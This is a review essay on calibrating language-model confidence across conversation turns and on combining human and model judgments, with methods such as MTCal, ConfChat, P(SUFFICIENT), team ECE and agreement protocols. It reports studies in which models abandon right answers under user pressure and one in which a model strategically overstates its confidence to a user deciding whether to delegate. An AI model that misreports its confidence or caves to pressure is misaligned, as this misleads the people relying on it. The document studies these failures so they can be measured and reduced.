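Zhang, Li and colleagues asked three models from 2024 short factual questions from the TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions collections. After each answer, a script replied with one of eight messages chosen at random. Some only expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one was an insult, and one suggested a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer, or after five replies.

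On TriviaQA, the error of Llama 3.1 8B's token-probability score rose from 6.4% at the first reply to 26.4% at the second, but the error for all replies pooled together was only 9.4%. Opposite errors may have cancelled in the pooled figure, as in the example above. The third and later replies may also have been better calibrated, because they come only from conversations in which the model had kept its answer so far.

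The model had become overconfident. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, across all three collections, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### MTCal, a correction for each turn

ECE itself makes a poor training target, because sorting answers into bands gives a learning algorithm no smooth slope to follow. Zhang, Li and colleagues' method, MTCal, uses a substitute:

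1. Collect conversations and compute the ordinary token-probability score of every answer.
2. Take the answers from one turn, sort them into bands by that score, and work out what share of each band is right. Repeat for every turn.
3. Average the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally as it processes the text, over the tokens of the conversation.
4. Feed that average into a small two-layer network, which outputs a confidence c.
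5. Adjust the network to make (band accuracy − c)² as small as possible, averaged over turns and then over conversations. The language model itself stays unchanged.

Suppose that at the second reply, answers with a score of 80% to 90% are right 55% of the time. The network learns to output about 55% for those answers, regardless of what it outputs for similar scores at the first reply.

The team trained the network on 800 questions from each collection and tested it on another 1,000. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, in percent, so a Brier score of 0.25 appears as 25.

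| Method | ECE@1 | ECE@2 | ECE@D | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6.4 | 26.4 | 9.4 | 22.2 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 12.9 | 26.4 | 11.5 | 23.2 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 19.8 | 28.1 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 | 25.9 | 27.8 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Same network, trained on pooled error | 6.6 | 21.3 | 8.4 | 22.6 |
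| MTCal | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

The sixth row is the most telling comparison. A network trained to reduce the pooled error did reduce it slightly, but left most of the failure at the second reply in place. Over all nine combinations of model and question collection, MTCal's error at the second reply was between 2.3% and 9.2%, against 15.5% to 49.5% for token probabilities. (For Gemma 2 on TriviaQA, another table in the paper gives 10.2% instead of 9.2%.)

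The Brier score improved much less than the calibration error did. This fits the training target, which is the same for every answer in a band, right or wrong. MTCal can learn to assign 55% confidence to a whole band, but the target gives it little help in telling which answers in the band are right. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have directly measured how well MTCal separates right answers from wrong ones.

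A simpler remedy also did fairly well. The team scored each later answer as if the model had given it straight after the original question, with the objections removed. Llama's token-probability error stayed between 7.0% and 9.4% over all five replies. Qwen2.5 7B's stayed above 20%, because this method removes the effect of the objections but not the model's initial miscalibration.

### Why MTCal's confidence can rise under pressure

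In one conversation, the model was asked to name the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. It answered "Henry IV" and repeated that answer after two objections, while MTCal's confidence estimate rose from 65% to 69% to 75%. The model then switched to "Henry of Grosmont", and the estimate dropped to 44%.

The rise to 75% may well be justified, even though it looks like escalation because nobody had supplied any evidence about English history. A model that keeps its answer under pressure is more likely to be right, as the nursing exam results suggested, and an external network can learn this from the data.

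What it learns depends on the users. The scripted users objected to every answer, right or wrong. Real users probably object more often to wrong answers, so 75% confidence may be too high for an answer that a real user has objected to twice.

### ConfChat

ConfChat uses MTCal's confidence to choose the words of the reply. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens and gives each a score:

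score = 0.4 × probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

From the second reply on, the method also scores the tokens the model might have written at that point if it were answering only the first question. It merges these tokens with those for the full conversation, adds the two scores of any token that appears in both sets, and picks the token with the highest score.

Suppose "Henry" scored 0.74 at the first reply. After an objection, its probability falls to 30% and its confidence to 65%, for a score of 0.51. "Edward" has a probability of 60% and a confidence of 40%, for a score of 0.48. A model that always picked the most probable token would write "Edward". ConfChat adds the scores from both replies, so "Henry" gets 0.74 + 0.51 = 1.25, while "Edward" stays at 0.48 if it was not on the first list.

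ConfChat raised accuracy by an average of 1.3% at the first reply and kept it fairly stable afterwards. It did better than both a prompt warning the model about misleading users and writing the confidence score into the conversation. It is slow because the model has to process every candidate token separately.

The adding rule also favours the model's first answer. That helps when users are wrong, as they almost always were in the test. On SciQ, the script suggested only wrong options. A driver who correctly tells the chatbot that it has misread her description might find a ConfChat model harder to persuade, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder.

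### Conversations in which clues accumulate

Zhang, Yang and colleagues wanted conversations where each turn makes the right answer easier to find. Two models playing Twenty Questions don't reliably produce them, because some questions don't narrow down the answer. So the team gave one model, the Hinter, a secret object or city and told it to offer a helpful but not obvious hint at every turn. A second model, the Guesser, gave its best guess and noted whether other answers still fitted the hints.

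The game ended when the guess was right and no other answer fitted the hints, so a lucky early guess could not end it. The team discarded games that never reached that point, which left 226 objects and 223 cities. For Bogor, in Indonesia, the first four hints were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The team added two existing sets of quiz questions whose clues run from obscure to easy.

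The tested models then read these fixed transcripts and guessed after each clue. Zhang, Yang and colleagues held that the models' confidence should match their accuracy at every stage and rise as clues arrive.

To measure the match, they placed each guess by how far through its game it came, so the third of six turns counts as 50%. They divided this scale into B stages and took the plain average of the gaps:

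InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here, b stands for a stage of the game, whereas in expected calibration error (ECE) it stands for a band of confidence. Like ECE, this measure doesn't show whether the model is more confident in its right guesses than in its wrong ones. Nobody can compute it during a live conversation, because the conversation's length isn't known until the end.

They measured the rise with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a game. τ is the number of pairs in which the later confidence is higher minus the number in which it is lower, all divided by the total number of pairs. Confidences of 30%, 50%, 40% and 70% give five rising pairs and one falling pair, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

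Even an ideal guesser would not always score 1. Someone who suspects Jakarta, which is on the coast, should become less confident on hearing that the city is inland. Confidence in the true answer is better to track, because true clues raise it on average. All the methods showed a steadier rise when the team measured it, but in a real conversation nobody would know which answer was true.

### P(SUFFICIENT) and its scores

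The team's own method, P(SUFFICIENT), works like P(True) but asks the model whether the clues so far are enough to conclude that the answer is exactly the one proposed.

The next table averages results across four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each cell gives InfoECE in percent, then τ.

| Method | Objects | Cities | Quiz (GRACE) | Quiz (TRICKME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
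| Stated confidence | 58 / 0.35 | 64 / 0.23 | 46 / 0.57 | 51 / 0.57 |
| Stated after reasoning | 60 / 0.52 | 69 / 0.48 | 63 / 0.57 | 69 / 0.57 |
| Agreement among samples | 36 / 0.27 | 54 / 0.15 | 23 / 0.46 | 27 / 0.46 |
| P(True) | 56 / 0.50 | 61 / 0.25 | 39 / 0.54 | 41 / 0.59 |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 34 / 0.52 | 24 / 0.71 | 24 / 0.59 | 31 / 0.63 |

The average of 63 in the second row includes a published figure that is very unlikely to be right. That figure is an error of 96% for a model whose guesses were correct 48% of the time. An error that large would require the model to have full confidence at stages where every guess was wrong and no confidence at stages where every guess was right. Without this figure, the average is 53.

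P(SUFFICIENT) rose most steadily on all four sets, but it was badly calibrated on most of them. Its calibration error ranged from 5.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B on cities, to 46%, for Qwen2.5 72B on objects. The paper's appendix gives about 35% for Llama 3.1 70B on cities, but the two Llama models seem to be swapped there, since the average confidences reported elsewhere in the paper fit the 5.3%.

The method also measures whether the clues are enough to settle the answer, which differs from the chance that the answer is right. If the clues leave two equally likely cities, a guess will be right half the time, but the ideal response would be 0% because the clues are insufficient. The method's good results on cities may come partly from giving low numbers on a task where the models were right only 13% to 19% of the time.

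P(SUFFICIENT) also changed after turns that added no information. When the team replaced a clue about a city with filler, such as the fact that it has roads, Llama 3.1 70B's P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 14% to 3%. After a real clue, it rose to 28%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues count the fall as a strength, because the method "penalises" useless turns. But the earlier clues were still there, so the filler should have left P(SUFFICIENT) unchanged. P(True) had the opposite problem on cities, rising after filler, and not only in the earlier Qwen2.5 72B case. Averaged over the four models, it rose by about 6 points after filler and 14 after a real clue.

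### When a rise is an error

The same rise in confidence that counts as a success in the clue games is often a failure in the persuasion test. A chatbot can't use the length of the conversation or the firmness of the user's writing to decide whether to become more confident. It has to judge whether the new message contains evidence, and the same message may also contain pressure. Calibration at each turn is a reasonable requirement in both settings, but rising confidence is a reasonable requirement only if the new messages are true and informative.

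Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these factors by varying only the user's second message. On 200 TriviaQA questions, Qwen2.5 7B corrected none of its wrong answers when the user asked again and two when the user agreed with it, but 65 when the user supplied the right answer. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 right answers. When the user objected without offering an alternative, it abandoned 71 right answers and corrected 12 wrong ones.

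Tran also measured several kinds of confidence on the same transcripts. This table shows what happened when the user argued for a wrong answer.

| Signal | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 50% to 38% | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Token probabilities | 23% to 41% | 0.85 to 0.63 |
| Network trained on first answers | 12% to 26% | 0.85 to 0.65 |
| P(True) | 22% to 20% | 0.85 to 0.86 |

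This model was underconfident both before and after persuasion. Its stated confidence fell from 28% to 10%, while its accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Someone who measured only stated confidence would conclude that persuasion had improved calibration.

P(True) performed well here, but Zhang, Li and colleagues found that its error rose from 31% to 38% with the same model and question collection. Tran's user messages always named a wrong answer, while most of those in the Zhang and Li study named none. No single confidence signal is yet a safe choice for every kind of user pressure.

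The user's agreement matters more than persuasion for mutual escalation. When the user told Qwen "Yes, that's correct", its token-probability score rose by 14 points and its accuracy fell by 3. The score rose by the same amount when the user just asked again, so in this model the rise seems to come from repeating an answer rather than from the user's agreement. Qwen's stated confidence fell by 10 points in both cases.

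### New users, longer answers and closed models

A correction fitted to one kind of conversation may fail in another. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained MTCal on TriviaQA and found that it worked almost as well on the other two collections, but they used the same eight messages to apply pressure each time, so they did not test it on messages from new users. Tran's network, trained only on first answers, became much worse at ranking answers after a single unfamiliar message.

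Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found the same problem in four newer open models, including Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B. They trained networks on single questions to detect missing information, then applied them to 423 conversations that revealed a task piece by piece. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, the networks classified the user's information as complete when one or two more turns were still needed. Networks trained on such conversations performed far better, but they did not outperform a classifier that only counted the user's words.

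MTCal's tests also stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, so they can't show whether confidence in a newly adopted wrong answer keeps rising. The driver is in that situation once the chatbot agrees with her. The model's answers in the tests were one to four words long, and MTCal gives one confidence number per reply, but a real reply about a car might contain six claims of very different quality.

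MTCal and ConfChat need the model's hidden states, and P(SUFFICIENT) needs its token probabilities. A company can apply such methods to its own models, but outsiders can't read a closed model's hidden states. They can instead run the same task several times and check whether the results agree. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested this on agents that use tools over many turns, and agreement was often the best predictor of success. However, this method applies to a finished task and doesn't track confidence from turn to turn, and agreement among samples did poorly in the persuasion test.

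There is very little direct evidence on closed models. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) put 15 questions to each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and followed up with neutral requests to elaborate. Claude's stated confidence fell by 3 points over five replies, and the other two models' confidence hardly changed.

The calibration errors in that study are too noisy to use. When Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions in fresh chats, its calibration error dropped from 33% to under 1% after the first round, although a model in a fresh chat can't have learned anything from the previous one. A third of the questions were also open-ended, with no single correct answer to score against.

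## Measuring and calibrating the person and the model as a team

A person and a model can each be well calibrated and still be too sure of the answer they reach together, because they may count the same information twice. Calibrating the model at every turn does not prevent this. Detecting the double counting requires a record of what each believed before they talked, and correcting it requires a rule for combining their judgments that accounts for how much information they share. Several such rules work well when people and models judge separately, but there is little evidence on how well the rules work in conversations.

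### How two calibrated partners become overconfident

Suppose that a worn bearing and some other fault start out equally likely. From the feel of the car, the driver is 70% sure that it is the bearing. From the car's repair history, the chatbot is 80% sure. If these judgments are independent, their odds multiply:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 9.33

Odds of 9.33 to 1 are a confidence of 90.3%. That is higher than either partner's own figure, and it is warranted.

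Now suppose the driver has no information of her own and repeats the chatbot's 80%. She is still calibrated, since the claims she gives 80% are true 80% of the time. The joint answer should stay at 80%, but anyone who treats the two statements as independent will multiply their odds of 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94.1%. Over many such questions, the pair would be right 80% of the time and overconfident by about 14 points.

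Most pairs probably fall between these extremes. In a simple model, each partner gets a noisy signal about a question with two possible answers, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the correct joint log-odds are:

joint log-odds = (person's log-odds + model's log-odds) / (1 + ρ)

This is the sum when ρ is 0 and the average when ρ is 1, where the second opinion adds nothing. The next table gives calculated results for four levels of correlation.

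| Correlation of errors | Correct confidence when both say 80% | Team accuracy over all questions | Average team confidence if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 88% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 82% | 89% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 89% |

Ignoring the correlation makes these equally able partners too sure of their answer, but does not change which answer they choose. Someone who checked only their accuracy would therefore miss the mistake in how they combined their views.

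### What to record

For each question, a researcher needs seven items: the person's initial answer and confidence, the model's answer and confidence, the final decision, the confidence in that decision, and the outcome. The person has to give her initial answer and confidence before seeing the model's reply, because afterwards the researcher can't tell how much of her confidence came from the model.

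The calibration error of the joint answers, or team ECE, is then the usual sum applied to final decisions:

team ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |team confidence_b − team accuracy_b|

The bands now group final decisions by team confidence. Team confidence is the person's stated confidence in the decision if she makes it, or the formula's output if a formula does. In the example where the driver repeats the chatbot's 80%, each partner's ECE is zero but the team's is 14.1%.

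A low team ECE doesn't show that the partnership is useful, so the researcher should also compare the team's accuracy with that of the better partner alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why beating the unaided person is too easy a test. If the AI is more accurate than the person, she can pass the test by always copying it, which leaves no obvious reason to involve her. A person who is right 64% of the time would gain 16 percentage points by copying a model that is right 80% of the time, but the team would be no more accurate than the model alone.

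The confidence scale also matters. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) has most of the data needed to calculate a team ECE. Participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AIs and rated their confidence before and after the advice. But they rated it from 0 to 6 rather than as a probability, so the ratings would first have to be converted to percentages.

### Why calibration alone is not enough

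Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a limit on fixed rules for combining two calibrated opinions on yes/no questions. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same partner, it can do worse than the less accurate of the two. An invented set of 130 questions shows how this can happen.

| Questions | Person | Model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
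| 80 | Yes, 80% sure | Yes, 80% sure | Yes |
| 20 | Yes, 80% sure | No, 67% sure | No |
| 20 | No, 67% sure | Yes, 80% sure | No |
| 10 | No, 67% sure | No, 67% sure | Yes |

The person and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Each says "yes" with 80% confidence 100 times and is right 80 times, and says "no" with 67% confidence 30 times and is right 20 times. Each is right on 100 of the 130 questions, or 77%.

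If the person and the model follow whoever is more confident, they get all 40 disagreements wrong and their accuracy falls to 62%. Averaging their probabilities or multiplying their odds gives the same answers. Calibration measures how often each partner is right at a given confidence, but not how often it is right when the other disagrees.

Even in this extreme example, a pair with records of past questions would notice that "yes" is right whenever they agree and "no" is right whenever they disagree, so they could answer every question correctly. Peng and colleagues show that partners can combine their judgments successfully if those judgments are independent, or if there is data on how the judgments relate to each other and to the outcomes. Peng and colleagues favour collecting data, because nobody can guarantee that a person and a model judge independently.

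They also allow one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated partner that is completely certain. One side could therefore make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. Confidence of 95% is not enough, because a partner that is right 95% of the time overall may be right far less often when the two disagree.

### Following the more confident partner

Following whoever is more confident works well on ordinary questions. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people judge separately which of two displays contained an odd item. He then paired them for analysis and took the more confident answer on each trial, after adjusting the ratings so that habitual confidence gave nobody an advantage. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Adding a third person raised the figure to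 71.9%. The partners never met, so the gain did not depend on discussion.

The rule fails when most people are wrong. In two other tasks, people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Koriat separated the items most people got right from those most got wrong.

| Whose answer | Items most people get right | Items most people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
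| More confident member on each item | 85.9% | 19.9% |

On the misleading items, the less confident member was the better guide, with 31.9% right.

Koriat proposes that people judge their confidence by how consistently the clues that come to mind support an answer. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so they are more confident in answers that are more popular. The popular answer is usually right. But when people choose between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia, the more confident person is more likely to be wrong.

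A chatbot that learned from people's writing may share some of their misconceptions. Suppose nearly everyone blames a worn wheel bearing for a hum that rises with speed, but in one model of car the hum usually comes from the tyres. The driver and the chatbot may then both be confident in the same mistake, and following the more confident one would not help.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct such errors, at least between people. In Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), 40 pairs of students compared the lengths of lines, first alone and then together. Half of the items were misleading. Overall accuracy was about the same alone (57.7%) and together (57.2%), because students did better together on the ordinary items but worse on the misleading ones.

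When a pair reached a wrong decision on a misleading item, their confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. It also rose, from 72% to 76%, on items where the two had initially disagreed, although disagreement should have made them less sure. A second experiment with geography questions produced similar results.

The rule only roughly describes what people do when they talk. When the students disagreed, they settled on the answer initially held with more confidence in 58% of cases in the line task and 65% in the geography task. They also changed their answer in about a tenth of the geography cases where they had initially agreed, which would never happen under the rule.

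### Confidence-weighted voting

Instead of letting one partner win outright, a team can count every vote in proportion to its confidence. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, did this with logistic regression. For a choice between A and B, the method amounts to:

log-odds of A = w₁v₁c₁ + w₂v₂c₂ + …

Each v is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B, c is that partner's confidence, and w is a weight fitted to past questions. Fitting gives a smaller weight to a partner who exaggerates, and to both partners if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the simple model above, a correlation of 0.4 would reduce each weight on the partners' log-odds from 1 to 0.71.

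Yáñez and colleagues used a test in which 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 models had to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's vote still improved every team of models, from one model alone to all three together. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only votes, adding an expert no longer reliably helped.

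Confidence probably mattered here because the experts and the models found different questions hard, and both tended to be more accurate when they were more confident. An expert's vote could therefore count most when the models were unsure. In a separate test with noisy photographs, weighting by confidence made no detectable difference to teams of people and machines.

The Llama 2 models came out in 2023. Yáñez and colleagues acknowledge that people may have little to add to a much stronger model, and they avoided the highest-scoring models on this test. The result is therefore good evidence for the method, but not evidence that an expert's vote would still improve a current model's answers.

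The weights also depend on how the partners made their judgments. Suppose a team fits weights of 0.71 to questions that the partners answered separately, then uses them after the person has read the model's reply and copied its 80%. The formula gives 88% (calculated), which is better than 94% but still 8 points too high. To combine judgments made after a conversation, a team has to fit its weights to judgments made the same way.

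### Bayesian combination with correlated errors

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues estimated the correlation directly. They had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task and gave a probability for every category.

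The method assumes that each partner has a hidden score for every category, which tends to be higher for the right one. The two partners' scores can be correlated, so both may give the same wrong category a high score. The method uses photographs with known answers to estimate how good each partner is, how strongly their scores are correlated, and how a person's hidden score turns into "low", "medium" or "high". It then applies Bayes' rule to new photographs.

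The scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A less accurate partner of the other kind can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one of the same kind. But a mixed pair beat both two people and two networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate.

Using confidence improved accuracy most on hard photographs. On the noisiest ones, combining the person's and the network's answers alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's three-level confidence ratings raised it to 68.6%, and adding the network's probabilities as well raised it to 72.2%. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, so the ratings are worth collecting. Yáñez and colleagues found no benefit from confidence when they applied their regression to photographs from the same collection, so the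 gain apparently depends on how the method uses confidence.

The correlation of 0.4 is between people and image networks that judged separately. It could be much higher between a language model and a user in the same conversation, and could rise from turn to turn as each adopts the other's views.

Some methods of combining the two judgments ignore the correlation between them. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines one that multiplies the model's probability for each answer by how often people respond as this person did when that answer is true. This is correct if the two judgments are independent given the true answer. If the model has already used everything the person can see, the method counts that information twice.

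Nalisnick and colleagues used the human answers collected by Steyvers and colleagues to test whether the best-calibrated model gives the best joint predictions. They made one network more or less confident without changing its answers, and the best-calibrated version never did. In another test, the network had photographs of skin lesions, while simulated people saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, none of which the network had. There, the best-calibrated network did give the best joint predictions. Improving a model's calibration reliably helps this kind of team only if the person has different information from the model.

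They also give another reason to record the person's confidence as well as their answer. In a simulation, even the best possible rule based on the model's probabilities and the person's answer alone was off by an average of 9 to 14 points within groups of cases that the person could tell apart. The errors cancelled across groups, so the team looked calibrated overall.

### Calibrating the person

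A formula can correct for a person's overconfidence, but it would be better if the person were less overconfident to begin with. People's confidence drifts towards an AI's, so the confidence figures the AI displays might reduce or increase their overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which the less calibrated display helped more.

The 300 participants, all novices, judged how likely pictures of white blood cells were to show cancer. They practised with feedback, then saw the predictions of an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally worked without the AI. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities that were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

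Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their ECE fell by 4.6 points. When they said 90%, the true chance was about 65% at the start and about 77% by the end (calculated from the average estimates, ignoring a slight bias against "cancer"). Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group.

They probably learned to be more cautious in general rather than to recognize which cells were hard, since their ability to separate cancerous from healthy cells improved no more than in the other groups. The same display might therefore harm people who start out underconfident. It also creates a conflict for a team that combines probabilities by formula, because the best figure for training the person is the wrong one for the formula. A system could use the calibrated figure in the formula and display the cautious one, but users could fairly complain if nobody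 told them.

### Agreement protocols

The methods so far take one judgment from each side. An agreement protocol instead lets the two sides exchange predictions until they nearly agree. The idea goes back to 1976, when Robert Aumann published a proof that two rational people with the same prior beliefs must also have the same current beliefs if those current beliefs are common knowledge between them. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two rational people with the same prior beliefs can nearly agree after a limited number of messages.

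Nobody is that rational. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition that they call conversation calibration. The model gives a probability, the person replies with hers, the model revises its own, and so on. They stop when two successive figures differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and then they learn the outcome. The next day they take up a new question. The model meets the condition if, at every round:

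average outcome when the person has just said v′ and the model replies v = v

For example, the bearing has to be worn in 75% of the cases where a driver says 60% and the chatbot replies 75%. The driver's replies have to meet the same condition. Neither the driver nor the chatbot has to be calibrated given everything said earlier in the conversation, which would take far more data to check.

If both sides meet the condition, then over a long enough series of questions they agree to within ε on all but a share δ of them, after at most this many messages:

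K = 1 / (ε²δ)

Average squared error falls by at least ε² on questions where a calibrated speaker moves at least ε away from the last figure. While more than a share δ of conversations are still going, each message therefore lowers the average squared error over all questions by at least ε²δ. Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such messages. It also follows that the final predictions are more accurate than either side's first ones.

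Agreeing to within 10 points on 90% of questions takes at most 1,000 messages. If the first predictions are at least as good as always saying 50%, the same argument lowers that limit to about 250 (calculated). These are worst cases, and real pairs might agree much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that a short chat is enough.

People who dislike giving probabilities can state what they would do instead, such as replacing the bearing or checking the tyres. The two sides then stop when each rates the other's choice as nearly as good as its own. With the same 10% tolerances, this takes at most about 100 messages.

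Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that turns any predictive model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to. No such algorithm exists for people, who might meet the condition with plenty of feedback, but a driver with one noisy car gets very little.

### When agreement wastes information

Two people can agree immediately and still miss an answer they could have worked out together. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that amounts to two coin tosses. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and they have to predict whether the coins differ. Seeing one coin doesn't help with that, so both say 50%, and because they agree, the conversation ends. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known the answer for certain.

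*Collaborative Prediction* therefore sets a stricter condition, which it calls having no "conversation swap regret". For every combination of the partner's last prediction and a side's own reply, no simple rule based on that side's information may predict better than the reply did. If both sides meet this condition and the conversation is long enough, the predictions in some round will be about as good as those of the best rule, from a chosen class, that uses both sides' information.

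This works only if, whenever the combined information beats a constant guess, at least one side's own information also beats it, if only slightly. The coin example doesn't meet this condition. In a conversation with a chatbot, a natural remedy is to exchange observations as well as probabilities. For example, "the hum gets louder in left turns" may be decisive for the chatbot even if it is worthless to the driver.

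### Echoes and strategic reports

A chatbot that repeats the user's figure can pass the test of conversation calibration. If the driver is calibrated and says 80%, the bearing is worn in 80% of such cases, so a chatbot that replies "80%" is calibrated too, and the two agree immediately. This does no harm as long as she treats the reply as a repetition of her own figure, but the chatbot may have failed to use information of its own, which the stricter condition would detect.

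If she takes the echo as a second opinion and moves to 94.1%, she no longer meets the condition, because the bearing is still worn in only 80% of such cases. Her average squared error rises from 0.160 to 0.180, whereas the theorem requires it to fall. The conversation also continues, since 94.1% is more than 10 points from the chatbot's 80%. If the chatbot echoes the new figure, she may count that as well. This is the runaway growth in the coupled equations, and the limit on the number of messages no longer applies.

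To detect the problem, a company could sort its recorded conversations by how much confidence the chatbot last expressed and how much the user expressed in reply, then compare each group with the outcomes. Ten confidence bands for each side would make 100 groups per round, so 1,000 conversations would average only ten per group. Doing this well would require a large service with reliable data on outcomes.

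The protocol also fails when one side misreports its beliefs for strategic reasons. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) points out that earlier agreement protocols assume both sides state what they really believe, and extends the theory to parties with different goals. A chatbot that reports 90% confidence when its information supports 70% would fail a calibration check over many conversations, but a single user has no way to run that check.

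Models sometimes misreport their confidence when they have a reason to. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model played an agent that reports its confidence to a user who must decide whether to delegate to it. The researchers tried six ways of wording the instructions and asking for the report, and the model often overstated its confidence under all of them. With one wording, it did so at least half the time in all 100 situations tested, and with another in 75 of them.

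The harm to a trusting user depended less on how often the model exaggerated than on how much information its reports carried about the agent's private signal. Across the six versions, the reports carried between 0.363 and 0.486 bits (a fair coin toss carries one bit), and the harm fell steadily as that figure rose. So a model that exaggerates but still sounds surer when it has good reason is less harmful than one that always sounds equally sure. Rewording the instructions can also reduce the harm without retraining.

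### Which methods have faced real conversations

The evidence for Koriat's rule, confidence-weighted voting and Bayesian combination comes mainly from judgments that people and machines made separately and that researchers combined afterwards. Mathematical proofs support agreement protocols, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* and *Collaborative Prediction* do not test them with people.

The closest test with a language model is Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*. Thirty medical students answered multiple-choice questions on paediatrics and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions, and the researchers measured its confidence by how often its repeated samples agreed. The students then discussed questions with the model for as long as they liked, and both answered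 again. Both the stronger and the weaker partner became more accurate.

Sheffer and colleagues used the confidence ratings to estimate beforehand how much a pair could gain, without imposing a rule for combining answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, but only 8 of the 20 to which it gives low confidence ratings, while the student gets 12 of those 20 right. If the model deferred to the student on exactly those questions, the pair would get 84 right, 4 more than the model alone. The ratings are useful here only if one partner's low confidence marks questions that the other answers better.

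Pairs of models had almost no such potential. When Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed 200 medical questions in pairs, the better model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%, while the weaker one's rose from 71.9% to 78.0%. The weaker model was not right more often than the better one at any level of the better one's confidence, so there was no good reason for the better model to defer.

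The students chose which questions to discuss, and discussed only 36% of them. They may have picked those where they expected the model to help, so the gain could be smaller on a random selection. The experiments with models and those with students also used different questions and formats, so it is risky to credit the difference to the human partner alone. The main outcome was accuracy, which doesn't show whether the students' final confidence was justified.

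In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people reported their beliefs repeatedly during four-turn dialogues with GPT-5, which provides a turn-by-turn record of their confidence. But the dialogues were about subjective propositions, which have no right answers, so nobody can calculate the team's expected calibration error (ECE). Using the same design with factual questions, and recording the model's confidence at each turn, would make this calculation possible.

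## Changes to the conversation that reduce unwarranted confidence

Some changes to a conversation reduce false confidence without weakening true beliefs, but few experiments test for both. An instruction to use only accurate information made a chatbot much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and no worse at refuting them. People who had to argue against their own answers became better calibrated. Researchers tested most other remedies only on false claims or wrong answers, so any drop in confidence looked like an improvement.

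Suppose 100 drivers are each 90% sure that a wheel bearing is worn, and 60 of them are right. A general warning about chatbots might lower everyone's confidence to 60%. The group would then be calibrated, but no driver would have a better idea whether to order the part. If the drivers had started at 60%, the same 30-point drop would have left them badly underconfident. An inspection would make the 60 drivers who are right more confident and the 40 who are wrong less confident. In an experiment that included only those 40, both the warning and the inspection would appear to work, because both would lower confidence.

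### What the model says

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it, discussed it with a chatbot and rated their belief again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory.

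The chatbot argued for its assigned side regardless of what the participant thought, which differs from ordinary agreement. The experiments show how much a restriction can limit a model instructed to mislead, but not how much escalation the restriction would prevent in everyday chats.

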